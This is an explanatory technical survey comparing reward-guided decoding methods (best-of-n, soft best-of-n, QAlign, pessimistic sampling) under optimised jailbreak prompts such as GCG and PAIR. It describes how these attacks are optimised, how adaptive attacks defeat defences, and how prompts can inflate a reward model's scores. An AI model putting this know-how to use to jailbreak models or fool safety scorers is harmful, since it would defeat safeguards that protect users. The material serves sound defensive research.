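# Reward-guided decoding under optimised jailbreak prompts: weighted sampling compared with best-of-n

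## Reward-guided decoding, best-of-n selection and optimised jailbreak prompts

A large language model answers a prompt one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y is p(y|x), the probability that the model gives exactly that answer to prompt x. Because the draws are random, the model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes refusal more likely but usually not certain. The *safe share* of a prompt is the probability that one answer drawn for it is safe.

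Reward-guided decoding aims to improve on a single sample from a language model, the base model, without retraining it. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt x and a candidate answer y and returns a score r(x,y), which stands in for a human judgement of quality or safety. A safety classifier, which labels text safe or unsafe, can also be the reward model if its score is used as the reward. A decoder can use the score to sample, making high-scoring answers more likely, or it can generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. The hard case for both methods is a prompt that an attacker has tuned by automated search to elicit an answer the developers trained the base model to refuse.

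### Sampling by reward and selecting by reward

The sampling approach aims at the *reward-weighted distribution*. It takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1:

p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ÷ Σ p(y′|x) · exp(r(x,y′)/β), where the sum runs over all possible answers y′.

The number β sets how closely the decoder follows the reward. When β is large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the weighted distribution is close to the base model's. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Weighting multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(difference in reward ÷ β), because the normalising sum cancels in the ratio. If safe answers score 1, harmful answers score 0 and β is 1/3, weighting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by e³, which is about 20.

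*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the usual reason for preferring this formula. Among all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the base model, the reward-weighted one has the highest expected reward. This divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, and it is 0 when they are identical. The guarantee applies to the reward score, regardless of what that score measures.

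Nobody can compute the formula, though, because the sum in its denominator covers every possible answer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call that sum intractable in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^450 different answers of 100 tokens. Every practical decoder of this family therefore approximates the formula, and the quality of the approximation matters a great deal under attack.

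*Best-of-n* requires neither the sum nor a choice of β. It draws n answers independently from the base model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward. Changing the scores in any way that preserves their order doesn't change which answer is returned.

*Soft best-of-n* draws the same n answers but picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It approaches best-of-n as β goes to 0 and an ordinary draw from the base model as β grows. If β stays fixed while n grows, the output converges on the reward-weighted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(1/(2β)) ÷ n. At β = 1/3 the numerator is about 4.5, so a few dozen draws get close. At β = 0.1, which follows the reward more closely, the numerator is about 5,500,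 so this worst-case bound guarantees a close match only with thousands of draws.

Other approximations intervene before the answer is complete. Zhao and colleagues start from simple importance sampling, which draws complete answers, gives each a weight and chooses one with probability proportional to its weight. If the base model supplies the draws and the weight is exp(r/β), this is soft best-of-n. Simple importance sampling can use the reward only once an answer is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends K unfinished answers in parallel and, as they grow, replaces poor ones with copies of promising ones. This requires an estimate of how promising each unfinished answer is. The ideal estimate averages exp(r/β) over every way the base model might continue. That sum is also intractable, so Zhao and colleagues train "twist functions" to approximate it.

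A decoder can also use such an estimate to weight one token at a time. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by the estimate for the answer so far plus that token, then renormalises. The sum for renormalising now covers only one vocabulary, tens of thousands of terms, which is manageable. The weighting has no built-in preference for safety. Zhao and colleagues used their method to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model for harmlessness training and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

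In Markov chain sampling, the program holds one complete answer, proposes a revision, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that compares the two. The rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, so the intractable sum cancels. The decoder QAlign works this way.

In practice, these methods differ in where their candidates come from. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n can only choose among n answers sampled from the unaided base model, so they depend entirely on *coverage*, the probability that the base model gives to the desired answers. Token-by-token steering can produce answers that the base model would almost never complete by itself, provided that the estimate for unfinished answers remains accurate on prompts unlike those in its training data.

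### Prompts written by an optimiser

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but optimised jailbreak prompts come from a search program. The useful facts about such a program are what it maximises, what access it needs and how much computation it uses.

The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which dates from July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explain the objective: add a string of tokens to a request that the model refuses, and choose the string so as to raise the probability that the answer begins with a particular phrase of agreement. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a loss to minimise:

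L(s) = −log p(y* | q ⊕ s)

Here q is the harmful request, s the added suffix, ⊕ means "followed by", and y* is the agreeing phrase. The method relies on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will usually continue. Because tokens are discrete, the program cannot adjust the suffix continuously. Instead, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements and keeps the one that lowers the loss. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the search only works on models that the attacker can run.

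The standard GCG loss includes neither a reward nor selection among several answers. GCG optimises the prompt against the base model's opening words, so any effect on a reward-guided decoder is a by-product.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a conversational attack designed for black-box access, in which the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the loop formally. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge function returns 1 if the reply counts as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. If the score is 1, the program stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise, it adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation history and repeats the loop.

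PAIR's objective is a judgement of the finished answer, so the target can be anything that returns text, including a base model wrapped in best-of-n. The loop stops at the first success on a single random draw, and a prompt with a safe share of 0.7 will succeed three times in ten. PAIR can therefore return a prompt that works only sometimes, because the stopping rule does not make it keep searching for one that works nearly always.

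GCG remains a standard reference attack, but it is no longer a demanding test. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the representative token-level method. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the company Hydrox AI, tested it on three open models using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B (the suffixes give parameter counts in billions). The attack succeeded more often on requests to write harmful code, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3% respectively.

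Tan and colleagues may be right to attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from three developers and differ in many other ways. The small search budget may also have contributed, because a search that stops early will look weakest on the models that take longest to attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put GCG's original budget at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 evaluations for a suffix of 20 tokens. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps with 100 candidates each, about a thirteenth of that.

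Nasr and colleagues have a more basic criticism, which is that defence papers tend to run GCG without adapting it to the defence.

- A *static* attack takes no account of the defence. Its prompts come from a fixed list, or from a search that ran with the defence absent.
- A *transferred* attack comes from a search on some other model, and the attacker simply reuses the prompt. Zou and colleagues found that GCG suffixes tuned on open models also worked on ChatGPT, for reasons they described as not fully understood.
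- An *adaptive* attack runs its search against the full defended system.

Papers define the adaptive attacker slightly differently. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker is a procedure that observes the outcome of each attempt on the deployed defence and revises the attack. The second paper studies prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. It found that several defences with low attack success rates under static attack let through as much as 50.0% under adaptive attack. The comparison used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50.0% figure does not estimate an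 average. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

A GCG suffix optimised on the base model alone, with full access to its weights, is still a static attack when it is tested on best-of-16. An adaptive attacker would have to include the reward model and the selection step in the search, generating and scoring sixteen answers for each prompt it tried.

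### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers report almost all of these results as attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, a second language model, or a crude search for refusal words. The choice of judge can change the rate a lot. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without refusal words as a success, the rate for the same attack rose from 62.6% to 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 39.9% to 68.7% on LLaMA-3.2-1B.

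Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as a measurement with an error model. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate, the fraction of really harmful answers it flags, and FPR its false positive rate, the fraction of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Then the expected reported rate is

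TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Two systems with the same α get the same expected score only if the judge makes the same errors on both. In one example, both systems have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's mix of false alarms and misses differs between the two systems.

This problem especially affects comparisons of decoders. Best-of-n returns whichever of n answers the reward model scores as safest. If the judge resembles the reward model (both may be safety classifiers with similar training data), best-of-n in effect picks the answer that the judge is most likely to label safe, even if it is harmful. The judge's TPR would then drop for best-of-n in particular, and the measured attack success rate would be lower than the true rate.

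Two 2026 audits of automated judges seem to contradict each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on answers that several attacks had drawn from four open models, and found accuracy only slightly above chance. One judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 (0.5 is guessing) at separating harmful from harmless answers, depending on the attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested six judges on two human-labelled sets and found far better agreement. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on the other. The HarmBench classifier, which both audits tested, reached 88.3% on one of Mu's sets but only 45% in one condition of the other audit.

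Most of the gap probably comes from which answers people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sent human labellers only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and keeps the real successes along with the answers StrongREJECT wrongly flagged. A judge can score near chance on these answers and still have high accuracy overall. Mu's sets have their own bias, since each comes from a team that also proposed one of the judges under test, such as JADES.

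When interpreting attack success rates, a judge's false positive rate matters more than its overall accuracy. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. With such a judge, a decoder that never gave a harmful answer would still show an attack success rate of roughly 4 to 6%, so a gap of a few points between two strong decoders is weak evidence that one is safer. Attacks that make many attempts create more chances for false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined one called Best-of-N, which perturbs a prompt at random, samples many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. (Best-of-n decoding also selects from many samples, but here it is used to avoid harmful answers.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the fraction of its "harmful"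 verdicts that people confirmed.

How a paper counts successes affects its reported success rate as much as its choice of judge. Some papers draw one answer per request, while others draw K and count a success if any of them is harmful. If one draw is harmful with probability p, the second rule gives a success probability of 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG, with one answer per request, and 0.89 for a rival method, with 392. With 392 draws, a request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time counts as a success with probability 0.98.

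Even a clean one-draw attack success rate doesn't determine how a reward-guided decoder would perform on the same prompts. For example, the 62.6% above would result if every prompt had a safe share of 0.374, in which case best-of-16 with a correct reward would almost never return a harmful answer. The same rate would result if 62.6% of the prompts had a safe share of practically zero and the rest always met a refusal, in which case best-of-16 would change nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama 2, where the one-draw rate stayed near 0.2 across most decoding settings while the spread of per-prompt probabilities changed considerably.

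### Two ways a prompt can win

A jailbreak prompt can defeat a reward-guided decoder in two ways. It can make safe answers so unlikely that the decoder has few to favour, or it can elicit harmful answers that the reward model scores too high, so that the decoder favours them. One prompt can do both, but the two problems need different remedies, and a decoder that withstands one may offer no protection against the other.

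Reducing the share of safe answers is the simpler case, because it works even against a perfect reward model. Suppose the reward always ranks safe answers above harmful ones, and a share s of the answers are safe. Suppose also that weighting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 20, from s/(1 − s) to 20s/(1 − s). Best-of-16 fails only if all sixteen answers are harmful, so it is safe with probability 1 − (1 − s)^16. Soft best-of-16 samples one of its sixteen answers, giving each safe answer 20 times the weight of a harmful one.

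| Safe share of the prompt | Exact reward-weighted distribution | Soft best-of-16 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

*Probability that the decoder returns a safe answer, assuming a correct reward.*

At a safe share of 0.2, both main methods greatly increase the probability of a safe response, and best-of-16 is clearly ahead. At 0.001, both usually fail. The exact weighted distribution is slightly ahead in the last two rows, but this doesn't show that it is the better method. When the safe share is small, the probability of a safe response is roughly 20 times the safe share for the weighted distribution and 16 times for best-of-16, and both multipliers were arbitrary choices.

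Lowering β makes the exact weighted distribution safer, but that distribution isn't available in practice, and a small sample may contain no safe answers. With safe answers scored 1 and harmful ones 0, lowering β from 1/3 to 0.1 raises the multiplier on safe answers from 20 to about 22,000. The exact distribution is then safe with probability 0.96, even at a safe share of 0.001. But soft best-of-16 with a tiny β is just best-of-16, and at that safe share its sixteen draws contain no safe answer in 98.4% of cases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* states the general condition that, to imitate the weighted distribution at small β, n must exceed 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of the best answer. Counting all safe answers together as the best answer, this requires more than 1,000 draws, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one safe answer requires about 3,000.

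The same limit appears in the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, or 1.84 for n = 16. Raising the safe share from 0.001 to 0.95 requires a divergence of at least 6.4 with any method. A better reward model or a better rule for choosing among sixteen answers can't reach that figure. That would require more draws, candidates from a source other than the base model's unaided sampling, or a fallback from outside the draws, such as a fixed refusal when every score is low.

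GCG's loss gives an attacker surprisingly little reason to push the safe share low enough to ruin best-of-16. Suppose an answer is harmful exactly when it opens with the agreeing phrase. Then lowering the safe share from 1 to 0.2 reduces the loss from a very large value to 0.22, and lowering it further to 0.001 reduces the loss by only another 0.22. An attacker who wants one harmful answer from an undefended model can also stop well before that point. An adaptive attacker, who scores each prompt on the decoder's final output, would have strong reason to continue. How far static GCG prompts lower the safe share therefore has to be measured, and the tests of Saffron-1 and SafeThink provide some measurements.

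Fooling the reward model is a different kind of attack, since it can succeed even when safe answers remain plentiful. There is good evidence that optimised text can shift a scoring model's output. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that an optimisation-based attack combined with long suffixes could substantially inflate the scores given by language models acting as judges. An attacker facing a reward-guided decoder has less direct influence over the scored text, because they control only the prompt and the base model writes the answer. However, r(x,y) also takes the prompt as input, so the reward model receives the attacker's suffix unless the developer removes it first.

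Best-of-n and weighted sampling give different results when some harmful answers score slightly higher than safe ones. Suppose half of the base model's answers are safe, 45% are harmful and correctly scored, and 5% are harmful but score slightly above the safe ones. Best-of-16 returns a harmful answer whenever one of those 5% is among its 16 draws, which happens 56% of the time. The exact weighted distribution, which multiplies the odds of a high-scoring answer over a low-scoring one by 20, returns a harmful answer about 13% of the time. The rate is lower because weighted sampling favours the misscored answers only slightly over the safe ones, which are ten times as common in the base model.

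If the reward error is larger, so that the misjudged answers score as far above the safe ones as the safe ones score above the rest, best-of-16 does exactly as badly as before because the ranking has not changed. The weighted distribution now gives the misjudged answers a weight of 400 instead of 20 and returns a harmful answer 67% of the time. Weighted sampling therefore protects against small errors in the reward, but an attacker who can produce large ones does better against it than against best-of-n.

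## QAlign and soft best-of-n: sampling instead of selecting under a flawed reward

Tests on ordinary prompts, with no attacker, give some support to the idea that weighted sampling tolerates errors in the reward better than best-of-n. The idea starts from a known defect of best-of-n, which is that increasing n past some point still raises the reward score of the returned answer but lowers its real quality.

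Suppose that one type of harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 under the base model, and that the reward model wrongly gives it the highest score. Best-of-n returns this type whenever it appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. That is 0.016 for n = 16, 0.64 for n = 1,024 and 0.99 for n = 5,000. A weighted sampler that multiplies the odds of this type by 20 raises them from 1/999 to 20/999, so it returns a harmful answer of this type with probability 0.02. Extra compute doesn't change that figure, because it only brings the sampler closer to a fixed target distribution.

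At sixteen draws the two differ little, though best-of-16 is slightly safer. Soft best-of-16 is safer still, at 0.009, because a harmful answer is as rare among its draws as among those of best-of-16, and a single one is then selected only 20 times in 35. The case for weighted sampling therefore applies to large n and to mistakes that are rare under the base model.

### How QAlign works

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) designed QAlign to approach the reward-weighted distribution using a Markov chain, a sequence of answers in which each depends only on the one before it. They adapted it from QUEST, an earlier method for machine translation. QAlign handles each prompt as follows.

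1. The base model writes a complete first answer.
2. The program picks a position in the current answer uniformly at random, keeps the text before it, and has the base model write the rest again.
3. The reward model scores the new version. The program accepts it with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × L_old/L_new}, where L is the length in tokens. If the program rejects the new version, the current answer counts again as the next member of the chain.
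4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the compute budget runs out.

When the two versions have the same length, the program always accepts the new one if it scores higher. It also accepts some lower-scoring versions, with probability 0.37 for a one-point drop at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 0.5. These downward moves keep the chain from settling on the best score it has found. The harmful type has base probability 0.001. If we assume for simplicity that every proposal rewrites the whole answer, the chain moves onto the harmful type about once in 1,000 proposals and leaves it about once in 20, so it spends roughly 2% of its time there.

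The acceptance rule for such a chain would normally include the base model's probabilities for both versions, but here they cancel because the base model writes the proposals. Only the reward difference and the length ratio remain. The length ratio corrects for a given cutting point being more likely to come up in a short answer than in a long one. QAlign therefore works with any model that can continue a given text, even if its owner reveals neither its weights nor its token probabilities.

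The chain produces a long list of answers, but the user wants only one. For questions with a definite result, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, Faria and Smith take the result that occurs most often. For open-ended tasks, they choose the answer most similar on average to all the others, as measured by ROUGE, which scores word overlap. QAlign therefore returns something closer to a consensus of many draws than to a single random draw from the weighted distribution.

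Each step rewrites half an answer on average, so a chain of 1,000 steps generates about half as many tokens as 1,000 independent answers. But the steps have to run one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its answers at the same time, so a user would wait noticeably longer for a reply from the chain.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign with a reward model they trained for mathematics. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and each method could use up to 4,096 solutions per problem. They set β to 1 because the chain then accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems.

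On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n beat QAlign over part of the range of budgets, but at larger budgets its error rate climbed while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable and best-of-n degraded more. QAlign eventually matched majority voting there, which is a modest result because majority voting doesn't use the reward model.

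The second experiment used a general-purpose reward model from Tülu 3, a fully open model family. The base model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 before its training on human preferences. β was 0.5, and every method had 1,024 answers per question. The baselines included weighted majority voting, which draws independent answers and gives each a vote of size exp(r/β), and a majority vote among answers from the version of Tülu 3 trained on preference data.

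| Method | Average | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5 | 59.3 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 72.6 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2 | 49.5 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 75.4 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| Majority vote, retrained model | 65.6 | 76.2 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 |

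*Accuracy in per cent with 1,024 answers per question, as Faria and Smith report it. MATH500 contains harder mathematics, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.*

QAlign beat best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but majority voting without any reward beat best-of-n by 8.8 points, so up to two thirds of QAlign's lead may come from voting rather than sampling. Best-of-n returns one of its 1,024 answers and gets no benefit from agreement among them. The baselines don't separate the effects of sampling and voting, which would take a single draw from the end of the chain or a vote among the highest-scoring answers.

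The weighted majority vote gives a partial check on whether weighting by the reward helps. With unlimited samples it would reach the same decision as QAlign, because it applies the same weights to the same base model. It trails the unweighted vote on average only because it did poorly on IFEval, the one open-ended task. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are about 52 for best-of-n, 60 for the unweighted vote, 62 for the weighted vote and 65 for QAlign. With voting held fixed, weighting by the reward therefore added about two to five points. This supports weighted sampling under a flawed reward, but much less strongly than the headline comparison suggests.

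None of these tests involved harmful requests, refusals or an attacker. TruthfulQA uses misleading questions, but the set is fixed and not adapted to the decoder.

Two features of QAlign that help with mathematics could hurt under a jailbreak. The first is the consensus step, which strengthens whichever kind of answer is in the majority. Suppose the similarity measure groups refusals together and harmful answers together. In the earlier example with a safe share of 0.2, the weighted distribution gives a safe answer with probability 0.83, so a consensus over a long chain would almost always be safe. With a safe share of 0.01, that probability falls to 0.17 and the consensus would almost always be harmful, which is worse than a single draw from the weighted distribution.

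The second is how the chain makes its proposals. Faria and Smith note that each new version shares its opening with the old one, which limits how fast the chain can explore. A GCG prompt targets that opening. Suppose a 200-token answer can become a refusal only if the chain cuts it within the first five tokens, which happens in one step in 40. With a safe share of 0.2, a chain that started on a harmful answer would need about 200 steps to produce its first refusal, while independent sampling would need five draws. The chain would need fewer steps if the model sometimes switched to a refusal halfway through a harmful answer.

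### How far to trust the score

Soft best-of-n targets the same distribution as QAlign but uses independent draws, so it can run in parallel. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the 1/n rate at which it approaches that distribution can't be improved in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most ε whenever β is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). To keep the divergence to at most 0.1, sixteen draws are enough for any β down to 0.5, and 1,024 draws for any β down to about 0.17. Extra compute thus lets the decoder follow the reward more closely, but the gain is logarithmic in the number of draws.

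Best-of-n makes the same trade-off implicitly. Faria and Smith show that, if the rewards of the base model's answers roughly follow a bell curve, best-of-n approximates weighted sampling with a β that falls as n grows. By their formula, the equivalent β is about 0.62 standard deviations of the reward at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. The two methods then give outputs with a similar typical reward, but the spread of rewards can differ.

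Selecting the highest-scoring answer can also resemble weighted sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n that takes the number of draws from a Poisson distribution and returns the highest-scoring answer. When the rewards are uniformly distributed and both methods are set to reach the same average reward, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds that of the weighted distribution by at most 0.007.

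Best-of-n uses one number, n, to set both how much compute it spends and how heavily it relies on the reward. This coupling, rather than picking the top answer, probably causes the damage. Someone who raises n to find more good answers also, perhaps unintentionally, puts more weight on the reward model's highest scores, where overestimates are concentrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most.

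In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how much any decoder can achieve with a flawed reward. They assume a true reward that nobody can observe, and define the reward model's error, ε², as its average squared difference from the true reward over the base model's answers to the prompt. A coverage coefficient, C, compares the base model with an ideal policy, and is large when the base model rarely produces the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the ideal policy is the base model restricted to safe answers, C is 1 divided by the share of the base model's answers that are safe.

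Their first result applies to every method that samples from the base model and scores the samples. In the worst case, the expected true reward falls short of the ideal policy's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

For example, an average squared error of 0.01 allows the reward to be wrong by a full point on 1% of the base model's answers. If 20% of the answers are safe, most of those must have roughly correct scores. If only 1% are safe, the reward model may be wrong about every one of them, and no rule for using its scores can help. A jailbreak prompt that lowers the safe share therefore makes a given average error more damaging, even if it doesn't affect the reward model.

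For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to constant factors, by the sum of two terms:

R · C · log(R/ε) ÷ N + √(N · ε²),

where N is the number of draws and R the largest possible reward. The first term is the risk of drawing no good answer, and it shrinks with N. The second is the risk of picking an overrated one, and it grows. They prove that the growth is real in some cases, so it isn't just slack in the bound. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can scale with ε^(2/3), where the best possible method achieves ε. If ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

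Their remedy is *pessimistic sampling*. It gives each answer a weight of

max{0, (r − λ)/β},

where λ is a threshold that makes the weights average 1 over the base model's answers. The program first estimates λ from a batch of N draws. It then goes through a batch of draws in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

These weights rise linearly with the score, while those in the reward-weighted distribution rise exponentially. The difference is large when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, exponential weighting can multiply the probability of a top-scoring answer by up to e^10, or about 22,000. Pessimistic sampling can multiply it by at most 11, so a rare answer with a mistakenly high score gains much less. Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible rate if β suits the problem,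 and that for any fixed β the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

This result also counts against QAlign and soft best-of-n, at least in theory. Huang and colleagues point out that the exponentially weighted distribution, which both methods try to approximate, can miss the optimal guarantee whatever the value of β. That distribution is optimal only for the measured reward.

In experiments, pessimistic sampling helped most with the weakest reward model. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 8,192 draws per problem on GSM8K, best-of-n with the smallest of four reward models reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided model, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimistic sampling 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, pessimistic sampling did better in eight of twelve comparisons, although many of the differences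 were within the margin of error. Pessimistic sampling also had an advantage because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues keep the existing decoders and look for the right setting, an approach they call *hedging*. They prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, or reverses direction once as the decoder follows the reward more closely. The theorem assumes uniformly distributed reward scores, which one can get by replacing each score with its rank.

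If true quality rises and then falls, the HedgeTune algorithm finds the single peak numerically. For soft best-of-n, the peak is the point at which a higher score no longer goes with higher true quality among the answers the decoder returns. Finding it requires a one-time sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, which could come from a slower, better judge.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality for the top 5%. Well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. When true reward had a peak, hedging reached it. Some of the small reward models were so poor that any steering reduced quality,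 so the best setting was to ignore the reward and sample from the base model.

Hedging's weak point against a jailbreak is its calibration sample. The best setting depends on how scores relate to quality for the prompts in that sample, and an optimised prompt may change that relation. The sample could include jailbreak prompts, but an adaptive attacker would then search for prompts unlike those. If the reward is so misleading on an attacked prompt that the best setting is no steering, the response comes from the base model alone, which the jailbreak already causes to comply.

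### Is well-tuned best-of-n already good enough?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. (Block also worked on the paper by Huang and colleagues.) They object to how the earlier work measures both error and success. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten greatly changes its squared error but doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so there may be no true numerical reward for the scores to be close to.

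Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that sample and score. Pessimistic sampling can be arbitrarily worse. They also note that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly matched or beat pessimistic sampling in the earlier experiments.

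The two results are compatible because one concerns expected reward, which accounts for how bad a bad answer is, and the other concerns win rate, which doesn't. A decoder that returns a slightly dull answer 2% of the time has the same win rate as one that returns dangerous instructions 2% of the time, if they are otherwise alike. Sriraman and Block explain that the examples behind the earlier lower bound rely on rare answers with extreme rewards, which barely affect the win rate. Such rare answers are the main concern with jailbreaks, so expected reward seems the better measure when some harmful answers are much worse than others.

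An attack success rate, however, counts every answer as either harmful or not. When the true reward can take only two values, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and both groups agree that best-of-n with the right n is close to optimal. They then disagree only about whether anyone can find the right n.

Choosing n looks difficult under attack. For two-valued rewards, the analysis by Huang and colleagues implies that the right number of draws is about log(1/ε) divided by the safe share, up to a constant factor. With ε = 0.1, that is about 12 draws for a safe share of 0.2 and about 2,300 for a safe share of 0.001. The developer sets n in advance without knowing the safe share, which depends on the attacker's prompt. Setting n to 12 will usually produce no safe answer on the harder prompt, while setting it to 2,300 risks a serious scoring error on each of thousands of answers to the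 easier one.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n still degrades when n is too large, and they propose a simple fix. The program draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, for example, it picks at random from the best 100. Someone still has to choose M, which sets how far to trust the reward, but N can be as large as the budget allows. Sriraman and Block prove that this version matches the guarantee of well-tuned best-of-n and doesn't degrade as N grows.

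The most direct test of soft selection on a safety measure comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator, either by adding noise to predicted object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They counted how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, across 60 tasks with ten attempts each.

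Without any selection, the robot succeeded safely in 43.8% of attempts. Best-of-75 raised this to 47.0% on average with the flawed simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. So selecting by a flawed score helped slightly overall but did harm in particular tasks. In one group of tasks around simulated people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

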